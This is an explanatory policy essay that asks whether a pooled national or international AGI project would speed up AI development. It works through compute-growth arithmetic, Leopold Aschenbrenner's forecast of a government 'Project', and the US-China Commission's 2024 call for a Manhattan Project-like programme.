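# Would a pooled AGI project be faster? What national and international proposals claim

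## What it means to say that a pooled project would be faster

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A few companies are trying to build it, each with its own computers, staff and trade secrets. Since 2023, governments, think tanks and researchers have proposed moving the work into one organisation, or adding a public one alongside the companies. Such a pooled project, national or international, would bring together AI computers, staff or money that would otherwise be split among several developers.

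American proposals tend to borrow the name of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a case where the US government acts on that idea and takes direct control of AGI development, much as in the government "Project" described by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Europeans more often speak of a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member countries fund together. Authors use that name for different designs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses it to mean countries sharing the cost of one large computing cluster, and possibly of the factories that make its chips.

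Much of the writing on pooled AGI projects claims or assumes that pooling would be faster, though supporters of the MAGIC consortium want a single project so that the work can go slower. Whether pooling would save time depends on which result is supposed to arrive sooner and what date it is compared with.

### AGI, the frontier and training compute

Definitions of AGI differ enough that a project could meet one well before another. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of tests psychologists give people.

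The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers that build them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, lists five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (now SpaceXAI).

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, about 25 times as much. Most arguments for pooling rely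 on training compute because more of it has consistently produced more capable models, and because chips are easier to count than talent or ideas.

### Four claims about speed

People who say that a pooled project would be faster may mean that the world would get AGI sooner, whoever builds it. They may mean that one country would extend its lead, measured in time, over its nearest rival. In Europe, they often mean that Europe would catch up from its current position behind. Or they may mean that safety work would come sooner relative to capabilities, so that builders know more about controlling a dangerous system when it arrives.

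Pooling can bring AGI sooner without widening a country's lead. Suppose that American companies, left alone, would build AGI in 2032 and Chinese companies in 2034. The US government merges the American companies and gains a year. China responds by merging its own companies and also gains a year. AGI now arrives in 2031, but the American lead is still two years. Hadshar and Davidson raise this possibility in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), and add that the lead could shrink if China were quicker at merging.

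A project can also widen its lead by slowing its rivals, without reaching AGI any sooner itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists two main goals for a hypothetical US national project: keeping powerful AI away from adversaries and advancing America's own capabilities. Tighter security and export controls serve the first goal and may delay a rival by a year.

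Catching up takes less compute than leading, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it falls perhaps twentyfold in a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to two hundredfold. Even a twofold reduction would help a European laboratory trying to match what American companies had built a year or two earlier. The laboratory could succeed with a fraction of the original compute and still have no effect on when AGI first appears.

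The claim about safety concerns the order in which safety and capability advances arrive. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that bringing all progress forward may also bring forward humanity's end, and suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. A project that brought both safety and capability research forward by a year would not change their order. A consortium that deliberately delayed AGI while its safety researchers kept working could fulfil the safety claim but fail every other test of speed.

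### How pooling could add speed

The proposals rely on five channels, in various mixtures:

- Merged computers would let one project train a larger model than any of its member companies could train alone.
- New public money would buy chips, data centres and power plants that private investors would not have financed.
- Legal priority, for instance under the US Defense Production Act, would move the project's orders for chips and power equipment ahead of other customers' orders.
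- Shared research secrets would give every team the best methods and data that any of them had found, and spare them the months they now spend rediscovering what a rival already knows.
- Gathered staff could divide up problems that separate companies now work on in parallel.

Of these, public money is the most likely to increase the world's stock of inputs. Merging, sharing and gathering rearrange chips, ideas and people that already exist, and legal priority mostly takes chips and power from others. Rearrangement can still help a project a good deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. If three companies each run the same experiment, a merged project could run it once and use the remaining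 compute for something new.

Money takes time to turn into working machines. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, at about two years. Pooling existing chips would avoid that wait, at least in principle.

How much computing power a merger would add depends on which company the merged total is compared with. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip), Anthropic probably had over 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the three would have had about twice as much computing power as OpenAI alone and about five times as much as xAI. The comparison with OpenAI is the relevant one for when AGI arrives, because a merger has to beat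 what the best-equipped company would have done anyway.

The baseline is what would have happened without the pooled project. That baseline is rising quickly, so a proposal that compares a future project with companies as they are today will overstate the gain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and in November 2026 it reported that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Companies also pool some computing power without government involvement. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

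### From compute to years

To turn extra compute into time, suppose that the leading developer's compute multiplies by *g* every year, and that pooling multiplies it by *m* at a stroke. Without pooling, the leader would have needed some number of years, *x*, to grow by that same multiple. So *g*ˣ = *m*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives *x* = ln *m* / ln *g*. In words:

years gained = ln(compute multiple) / ln(yearly growth factor)

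If pooling gives a project three times the compute it would otherwise have, and compute in the field triples each year, the project makes a one-time gain of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1 year. Five years later it is still one year ahead of where it would have been, because its compute still triples each year.

This is a one-off gain on an existing trend. A higher rate of progress would bring a much larger gain. If pooling raised the yearly growth factor from three to four, the project would gain about three months in every year that the faster growth lasted. After four years it would be a year ahead, and its lead would still be growing. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the same distinction for human progress in general. He calls a shift of the whole path to an earlier date an "advancement", and keeps "speed-up" for a lasting change of pace, such as achieving in 100 years what would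 have taken 101 and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. He warns that many apparent speed-ups are only advancements, because someone merely brought forward a change that was going to happen anyway.

Merging companies gives an essentially one-off gain, because the same companies can't be merged twice. Public money could raise the rate of progress, but only while it makes total spending grow faster than it would have under the companies alone. Growth theory gives some reason to expect a one-off gain rather than lasting faster progress. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) models whole economies and finds that a temporary rise in the share of savings that goes to research makes technology grow faster for a while, then correspondingly slower, with no lasting effect. A permanent rise leaves technology at a higher level, but growth returns to its old rate.

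AI might be an exception, because AI systems now help with AI research, and each gain could in principle lead to further gains. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They find that progress would accelerate, even with no growth in staff or compute, if each added point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising. If the figure reaches 15%, the conversion above would no longer be reliable, because it assumes steady growth. A lead of a few months could then mean a much wider gap in ability than it does now.

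The formula's result is also sensitive to the growth factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Doubling a project's compute is worth about five months at the faster rate and nine at the slower. Either rate is reasonable, depending on whether the question concerns the largest training runs or the supply of new chips.

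A more serious limitation is that the formula counts years of compute growth, not years until AGI. Better algorithms and data also make models more capable, and researchers account for these with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency. Suppose that in the field where compute triples each year, software efficiency also triples each year, whether or not anyone pools. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, and three times the compute gains ln 3 / ln 9, or half a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, the one-year gain shrinks to about four months.

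That discount may be too large. A project with more compute can run more experiments and so improve its software faster, and a project that shares secrets starts with better software. Epoch AI also points to evidence that some of the measured software gain comes from methods that help more at larger scale. If so, extra compute would also bring part of the software gain. Still, a one-year gain in compute does not by itself show that AGI would arrive a year earlier. Without a further argument about software, AGI would probably arrive less than a year earlier.

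### What to ask of a proposal

Any proposal that promises speed raises five questions. Would the project be faster at building the world's first AGI, securing a national lead, helping a region catch up, or advancing safety relative to capabilities? What baseline is it compared with, and does that baseline keep growing until the project opens? How much faster would it be, in years rather than in dollars or chips? How would pooling produce the speedup? Which losses must be subtracted from it?

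The most obvious drawback of pooling is transition delay, the time lost while separate organisations merge, move, vet their staff or rebuild their systems. If a merger adds the equivalent of one year of compute growth but stops work for eight months, the net gain is four months. Hadshar and Davidson add that a single project might not be faster because it could have heavier bureaucracy and, without competition, weaker innovation. Epoch AI's estimate that a US project could gain one to two years covers only compute scaling and does not account for these drawbacks.

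## Leopold Aschenbrenner's government "Project"

The best-known account of an American pooled project comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. By the time the essays came out, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He spends most of the series forecasting what AI companies will achieve, and in the chapter *IV. The Project* he forecasts how the US government will respond.

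Aschenbrenner uses AGI in a narrower sense than most. The *Retrospective Book Review* of his series in the newsletter AGI Friday takes him to mean a system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, with no physical skills required. He expects such systems to soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human.

### A forecast more than a proposal

Aschenbrenner expects that after a few more jumps in AI capability, officials in Washington will realise AGI is close and the government will take charge. He predicts that the leading companies will merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He also expects a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location and democratic allies to join the effort. He thinks this could happen without nationalising the companies, which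 could work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing firms.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive": the Project will happen whether or not people like it. Officials wanting control would be enough to make that forecast come true, even if the Project were no faster than competing companies, so its inevitability wouldn't be evidence that it would work well. But he also recommends the Project as the only sane option, and thinks an early start would be better than a late one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea that he is merely describing. It calls his account "performative", arguing that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

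His dates, gathered from several chapters, are these:

| Date | What Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|
| By mid-2026 | American companies leak key AGI breakthroughs to China |
| 2026 or 2027 | A frightened Washington debates an AGI Manhattan Project |
| 2027 | Companies could plausibly reach AGI |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The Project gets under way |
| 2028 or 2029 | AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up enormously (an "intelligence explosion") |
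| 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

On this timetable, the Project has little chance to bring AGI forward, because it starts at about the time AGI arrives and a large new data centre takes roughly two years to build. Aschenbrenner gets the 2027 date in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* by extending trends at separate companies. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow about threefold a year, and he adds gains from techniques that make existing models more useful, such as having them reason step by step. None of these gains depends on a merger, though pooling could still shorten the time between AGI and superintelligence.

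### What he writes about speed

The chapter on the Project has only a few remarks about speed. Aschenbrenner expects a trillion-dollar computing cluster to be built "in record-speed". He wants to "bundle Western efforts" by bringing together the best scientists and using every GPU (the chip that does most AI computing) the Project can find. He thinks a united effort that included Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries would have more resources and talent and would control the whole supply chain. He says whoever leads the Project will have to build AGI fast and put the economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions of GPUs.

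Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how much time any of this would save, or say what baseline he is comparing against. Some of the allied resources already serve American companies. He wants Britain included because of DeepMind, which Google owns, and Asian suppliers sell to American chip designers.

The missing baseline matters most for the cluster, because Aschenbrenner expects companies to build enormous ones anyway. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he summarises the main results of his chapter on the race for a trillion-dollar cluster. He thinks a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, with about 100 times the compute used for GPT-4, is very likely by the end of 2027. He considers it plausible that one costing over $100 billion, with close to 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, will exist by then, and mentions rumours that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning one. His argument that the will and resources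 exist to build a trillion-dollar cluster seemed plausible to AGI Friday.

Under his trends, if compute grows threefold a year and cost rises at the same rate, the cost of the largest cluster would go from $100 billion to $1 trillion in about two years. Companies that had a $100 billion cluster at the end of 2027 would have a $1 trillion cluster around the end of 2029. A government project that started in 2027 and took two years to build would finish at about the same time. Public money would make a difference if private investors refused to pay for the tenfold increase.

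Government could help more with electricity. In *The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that the main obstacle to the largest clusters will be industrial capacity rather than chips, especially the 100 gigawatts of power that a trillion-dollar cluster needs. He writes that American power projects can spend a decade in environmental review and permitting. Faster permits could save years, but the government could grant them to separate companies without pooling their work.

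Aschenbrenner's remarks on speed also omit the sharing of research secrets, which on his own premises may be the most promising way for pooling to speed up the work. He expects the companies' methods to diverge, so that one company could get stuck while another makes a breakthrough. Sharing would most help the companies that were behind, and would help the leader only where a rival had found something it lacked.

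### Reasons for wanting a lead

Aschenbrenner spends far more of the chapter on security and control than on speed. He argues that private companies can't keep Chinese intelligence from stealing their work. He doesn't want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to command something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. He thinks competition will push some companies to neglect safety during the intelligence explosion. He also thinks only the American government can stabilise the international situation and stop hostile states from building superintelligence.

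The argument about command has no bearing on speed, since it would be just as strong if the Project were slower than the companies. The other arguments mostly concern keeping a lead over China or using it well. Aschenbrenner writes that with a two-month lead, the United States would have to race through the intelligence explosion without pausing to check that its systems were safe. With a two-year lead, it could delay for six months at a critical moment. Competing companies would all have to agree to such a delay, whereas a merged project could decide on it alone, so one benefit he expects from pooling is the ability to go slower at such a moment.

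AGI Friday doubts that it helps to frame AGI development as a race, because the harder countries race, the less likely they are to work out how to control AI. If they fail, it hardly matters which of them built AGI first. Aschenbrenner would answer that a large lead makes it possible to stop racing. That holds only if the leader uses the lead for safety and China doesn't respond to the Project by speeding up.

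### How many months security could be worth

Aschenbrenner's best argument about time concerns theft. In *Lock down the labs* he worries about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and algorithmic secrets, the methods for building one. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished system. If China stole the weights of a system that could automate AI research, he writes, it could start its own intelligence explosion immediately and any American lead would vanish. Stolen methods would be worth as much to China as a cluster ten or more times larger, and he thinks the American advantage in methods could grow to equal a cluster a hundred times larger.

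He doesn't convert these multiples into years, but his growth rates imply that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If China's effective compute grows at the same rate, an advantage worth ten times the compute equals a one-year lead, and a hundredfold advantage equals two years. This is close to the lead of one to two years that he hopes to protect.

Security also slows research, because people who need clearances, work in sealed rooms and can't talk freely to colleagues get less done. Aschenbrenner argues that America is still better off making progress at 90% of its present speed and keeping the results than going at full speed and having everything stolen.

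If American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and China would take 48 without stealing anything, the American lead would be 24 months. Strict security that slowed American research by 10% would delay American AGI to about 27 months and cut the lead to 21. But Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought that China, if it made theft its top priority, could probably get the weights even after an all-out private security effort. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the probability down to single digits. If the chance of theft is 50% without the Project and 10% with it, and a theft eliminates the lead, the expected lead is 12 months without the Project and, after the 10% slowdown, about 19 months with it.

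In this example, the Project adds seven months to the expected lead, but AGI arrives almost three months later. If security slowed research by about 30% and the chances of theft stayed the same, the benefit to the lead would disappear. A slowdown that large is possible. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security good enough to stop a state would slow safety and capabilities research "a lot".

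It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires pooling, because the government could provide guards, vetting and expert help to several companies at separate sites. A merged project would leave fewer sites to defend, though Hadshar and Davidson reply that it might attract stronger attacks.

Timing matters more than readers might infer from Aschenbrenner's 90% figure. He thinks securing model weights takes years of preparation, including new hardware and different data centre designs. If the government waits until superintelligence is close, it will have to choose between pressing ahead with weights that China can steal and stopping until the security is ready. He also expects strict measures to slow research much more if companies must adopt them all at once. This is a good argument for starting security work early, which companies could do before any merger.

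### A decade of progress in a year

The most dramatic speed claim in the series rests on automating AI research. Aschenbrenner writes that the Project's leaders will oversee a hundred million AGIs making a decade's progress in a year. He explains in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* that once AI systems can do an AI researcher's job, their owner can run enough copies to equal perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading company. He expects bottlenecks to keep progress from speeding up in proportion, but he thinks a tenfold speedup is plausible. A decade of algorithmic progress, worth at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute, would then take a year or less.

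A single company with AGI and enough chips could do all of this. Merging three equal-sized companies would triple the number of human researchers, but that hardly matters compared with a more than 100,000-fold increase from automation.

Pooled chips could matter more, because Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck. Millions of automated researchers would have to share the same machines. The best counterargument he has heard to an intelligence explosion came from his friend James Bradbury, who noted that tens of thousands of academics contribute little to progress at the frontier. Bradbury thinks this is because they lack compute. If Bradbury is right, a project that combined several companies' chips could shorten the intelligence explosion.

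Part of Aschenbrenner's reply to Bradbury weakens the case for pooling. He mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI, yet DeepMind's algorithms didn't seem to him to be improving much faster. A rumour from 2024 is weak evidence, but it suggests that pooling several companies' chips might help less than expected. He also expects automated researchers to get at least ten times as much out of each unit of compute by avoiding bugs and choosing better experiments, which they could do without a merger.

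### A late and clumsy government

Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted" in starting the Project, as it was with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for a grant of $6,000. American officials ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941, and full-scale work began only that December. Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted Einstein's letter, believed that official slowness had delayed the bomb by at least a year.

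In 1940 little would happen until the government paid for it, so each year the government delayed was lost. AI companies, by contrast, will keep working while the government hesitates. A late start would therefore lose less time, but the merger would then interrupt research at its most productive. Aschenbrenner says the country will need a "couple years" before the intelligence explosion to improve security, prepare officials and get a merged laboratory working. He doesn't estimate by how much research would slow during that time.

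Aschenbrenner also does not know how to make the Project effective. He calls its competence perhaps the most important open question and says hardly anyone has worked on it. In a footnote he passes the problem to the Progress Studies movement, whose members study what makes science and technology advance. In *V. Parting Thoughts* he describes the scenario in the series as the single most likely one, but says he has almost certainly got important parts wrong.

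### His forecasts in December 2026

Several of Aschenbrenner's predictions about AI had come true by November 2026, according to Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026). Witt lists that AI systems outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks, traditional software firms are struggling, and Chinese spies have targeted AI companies. Spending on AI infrastructure also rivals the US defence budget, which Aschenbrenner had forecast for 2027. Spending reached this level without the Project, so the baseline that a project must beat has risen about as steeply as he expected.

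Aschenbrenner's prediction that companies would leak their key breakthroughs to China by mid-2026 is harder to check. Spies may target a company without getting what they want, and neither side has much reason to announce a successful theft.

Aschenbrenner was right about the political mood, but the Project has yet to appear. *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (Oliphant, 2026) described alarm in Washington in September. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will reach out to groups ranging from consumers and religious organisations to AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump didn't say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The leading companies remain separate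 competitors. Aschenbrenner's window for the Project runs to 2028, so he could still be right.

*AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a letter of 24 November to investors in Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. In it, he argues that AI has begun to accelerate its own development and that 2027 could bring roughly three years' worth of progress. This forecast is close to the slower of his 2024 schedules, in which partly automated research tripled the pace in 2027 or 2028. He has money at stake, since his fund has profited from buying shares in data centre suppliers. If he is right, a merger that stopped the companies' work for four months in 2027 would lose as much progress as they used to make in a year.

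## The US-China Commission's call for a Manhattan Project-like programme

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended an American race to AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Mike Kuiken, a commissioner, explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress approved closer trade but wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. The Commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then sends Congress a report with recommendations that Congress is free to ignore.

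The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations and places the AGI programme first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the whole report, which also covers Taiwan, consumer products and the Middle East, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them favoured an AGI programme.

### What the Commission asked for

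The recommendation also appears in the report's technology chapter, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. The Commission wants Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI, and lists two specific actions:

- Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others". The work should advance "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership".
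- Congress would direct the defence secretary to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority a government order can have, so that the project "receives national priority".

The Commission doesn't give a budget, a deadline or an estimate of how much time the programme would save, and it doesn't say who would run it. It also doesn't ask companies to merge, share research secrets or combine their chips, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each sign a contract and keep competing.

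Even the goal is unclear, because the Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled a good lawyer or engineer in their work could meet the first standard there but not the second. Years could separate the two, so anyone judging whether the programme had brought AGI forward would first have to choose between them.

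"Acquiring" is also ambiguous, because a government can acquire a technology by buying it from the company that built it. Contracts might therefore give a government AGI sooner without making the company finish building it any sooner.

### How a DX rating moves an order forward

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. Under the Act's rules for industry, an order can be rated DO or DX. A supplier must fill DO orders before ordinary commercial ones if that is the only way to deliver them on time, and DX orders before both. Suppliers pass the rating on to the firms that make their parts, so the priority applies down the supply chain.

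Suppose a factory makes ten large transformers a month and has a two-year backlog. A new data centre orders 30 of them. Without a rating, it will have all 30 after 27 months. With a DX rating, it could have them after three months, but the factory would still make ten a month, so everyone already in the queue would wait three months longer.

The data centre would open sooner, but by much less than those two years. If the rest of the construction takes 24 months, the data centre will open after 24 months instead of 27. To save more time, the project would have to speed up whatever step now took longest, which might be getting a building permit or a gas turbine.

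The effect of a DX rating also depends on whose orders are delayed. If the project moves ahead of a housing developer, more of the country's electrical equipment goes to AI, but if it moves ahead of another AI company, the project gains the time that company loses. The Commission wants the rating to cover items across the AI industry. If every AI company's orders had a DX rating, the companies would move ahead of customers outside AI but not ahead of one another.

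The rating gives the government less power over the supply of advanced chips, the most important component. The USCC notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design. American law could require Nvidia to serve the project first, but it couldn't require a factory in Taiwan to produce more.

A government can still help a project a lot with priority and money, without merging the companies involved. In 2007 the Pentagon gave the mine-resistant trucks it wanted for Iraq a DX rating, its highest procurement priority, and bought them from several competing manufacturers. An AI programme could likewise give priority and money to several competing developers.

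### How much time the money could buy

Multiyear contracts could help where companies hesitate to build things that take many years to pay for themselves, such as power plants. A government promise to buy computing power for ten years would make a power plant easier to finance. The gain depends on how much the contracts add to private spending, which is already hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

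Suppose the leading developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, and its compute triples each year. A contract that paid for another $10 billion of compute would give it 10% more, equal to about one month of growth. A $100 billion contract would double its compute, equal to between seven and eight months of growth. If the government paid for data centres that the company would have built anyway, there would be no gain.

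The speed the Commission implies would therefore come from public money and legal priority. Either could help without pooling, so the recommendation is weak evidence that one merged project would be faster than several well-funded competitors.

### China's record with state direction

The Commission's own chapter gives reasons to doubt that state direction can speed up technology. The Commission says China's weaknesses include inefficiencies "inherent in its state-directed innovation system". It also describes the United States, where the market plays a larger role, as the world leader in AI models.

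Its most pointed evidence concerns guidance funds, which mix Chinese state money with private investment and steer it towards industries such as AI. The Commission quotes Ngor Luong, Zachary Arnold and Ben Murphy of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who found that "most guidance funds fail to live up to their ambitions". They blame unrealistic goals, bureaucracy, poor managers, fear of risk and a lack of market discipline. An American programme that handed out contracts quickly and in large amounts could run into several of these problems.

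Chips are a harder test because China has spent so much on them. The chapter cites an estimate that state-led investment in the Chinese chip industry passed $150 billion between 2014 and early 2024, and a further fund of $47.5 billion followed. Yet in August 2024 Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind the world leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. They might have been further behind without the money, but a decade of funding and political priority didn't make up for the limits that the United States and its allies had put on their access to the best equipment.

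Other Chinese programmes worked. The Commission credits state support with helping young industries grow large enough for their costs to fall sharply, and China now has a clear advantage in batteries and electric vehicles. Large national research programmes also supported the Tianhe-1A, once the world's fastest supercomputer, and a national project led to China's first atomic bomb test in 1964. These are better precedents for an AGI programme than the guidance funds, because each had a definite technical target. But the engineers who built the bomb knew that one was possible and roughly how it worked, while nobody has yet built the system that the Commission describes.

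China has also tried pooling. From 2016 it reorganised hundreds of public laboratories that its leaders considered fragmented, with too much money going to weak projects. They wanted fewer, stronger institutions under closer Party control. The Commission describes the reform's aims but gives no measure of whether research went faster afterwards. Meanwhile, Beijing was spreading other money more widely through its "Little Giants" scheme, which since 2019 has supported tens of thousands of small and medium-sized companies, many of them making specialised parts.

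An American programme, which would rely on companies that already lead the field, could still succeed. But the Commission doesn't say how the programme would avoid the failures its own chapter describes.

### Whether China is racing

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the recommendation on the day it appeared. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely searched the Commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that America race to build it.

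Lovely did find that China aimed to lead in AI. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth one trillion yuan. He considered this an ordinary industrial growth target, much too modest for a country expecting machines that could do nearly all intellectual work. He objected that the Commission had recommended a race without showing that anyone else was racing, though he was careful not to rule out that China was.

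He also found mistakes that made him doubt the Commission's grasp of the technology, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

One reader welcomed the criticism but thought much of it missed the point, because someone can get the details of AI products wrong and still understand that AGI would matter enormously. The reader added that a 2017 plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, since almost everyone had changed their minds about AI in between. Lovely replied that the commission's job was to study this subject, so its failure to find evidence that China was racing to build AGI was some evidence that it wasn't.

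The reader is right that the errors don't settle whether AGI matters, but its importance doesn't show that this programme would bring it sooner or that America needs the programme to stay ahead. The reader also thought China hadn't started racing yet and that an American push might prompt it to. If the Chinese effort then sped China up more than the programme sped America up, America's lead would shrink.

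Later work suggests that the competition is broader than a race to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along "other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026), written by one of the Commission's own working groups, takes a similar view. It argues that China can build an advantage by using AI throughout its factories and collecting the resulting data. Open models, which anyone can download, reduce the computing power needed for this. The group warns that China could therefore gain ground even if American export controls limited its training compute. An American programme that reached AGI a few months earlier might not affect that contest much, unless AGI quickly transformed manufacturing.

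China's AI companies have also developed as rivals. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls their domestic competition brutal. If that competition made them strong, America has less reason to think it must merge its own companies to keep up.

### The comparison with the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project comparison spread beyond the Commission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026). In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, written in September 2026, Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that they help in one respect, by drawing attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. But a president who launches a missile causes harm directly, whereas a company that releases an AI model may cause it later, through other people's use of the model.

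Gibbons wants to create "space and time" for the government to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A programme to reach AGI as soon as possible would leave the government less time. It could serve that goal only if it produced a large lead over China and the government then used that lead to slow down, as Aschenbrenner hopes.

The original Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent for the idea that pooling saves time by ending duplication. Its leaders didn't know which method of producing bomb material would work, so they built plants for several at once, accepting great waste for the sake of speed. AI companies do something similar when they pursue different research ideas in parallel, but they hide their results from one another, while the Manhattan Project's leaders could share results between teams where they chose to.

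### What the Commission recommended next

The Commission didn't make the AGI programme a public priority again the following year. Its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) highlights ten of its 28 recommendations. Nine of the ten are public, and none calls for an AGI programme. The tenth is classified and concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, so outsiders can't tell whether it calls for one.

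The public recommendation on AI chips is meant to preserve America's lead by holding China back. The Commission wants the US government to track advanced chips after export. It also wants Chinese customers to rent the most powerful permitted chips through the cloud instead of buying them, so that the US government can cut off access. This could widen the American lead without making American AGI arrive any sooner.

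The Commission was more specific about quantum computing than about AGI. It asked Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, and named cryptography, drug discovery and materials science as the areas where the United States should achieve an advantage. The 2024 AGI recommendation gave neither a date nor specific areas in which to test success.

In its 2025 report, the Commission also argues for pooling government offices. It wants to combine several agencies that handle export controls and sanctions, because it thinks dividing the work weakens accountability and enforcement. The Commission concedes in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) that this would probably take several years, and asks Congress to strengthen the existing export control office in the meantime. Merging AI companies could be harder still, since they have private shareholders,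 incompatible computer systems and staff who can resign and join a competitor. If it took as long, the delay could easily exceed the time saved by pooling.

The Commission published its next report on 18 November 2026. The contents page of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists an AI chapter on China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a news summary in Chinese, describes the main proposals among the report's 30 recommendations. These include security checks on Chinese open models in sensitive uses and a national initiative on data, but not an AGI programme.

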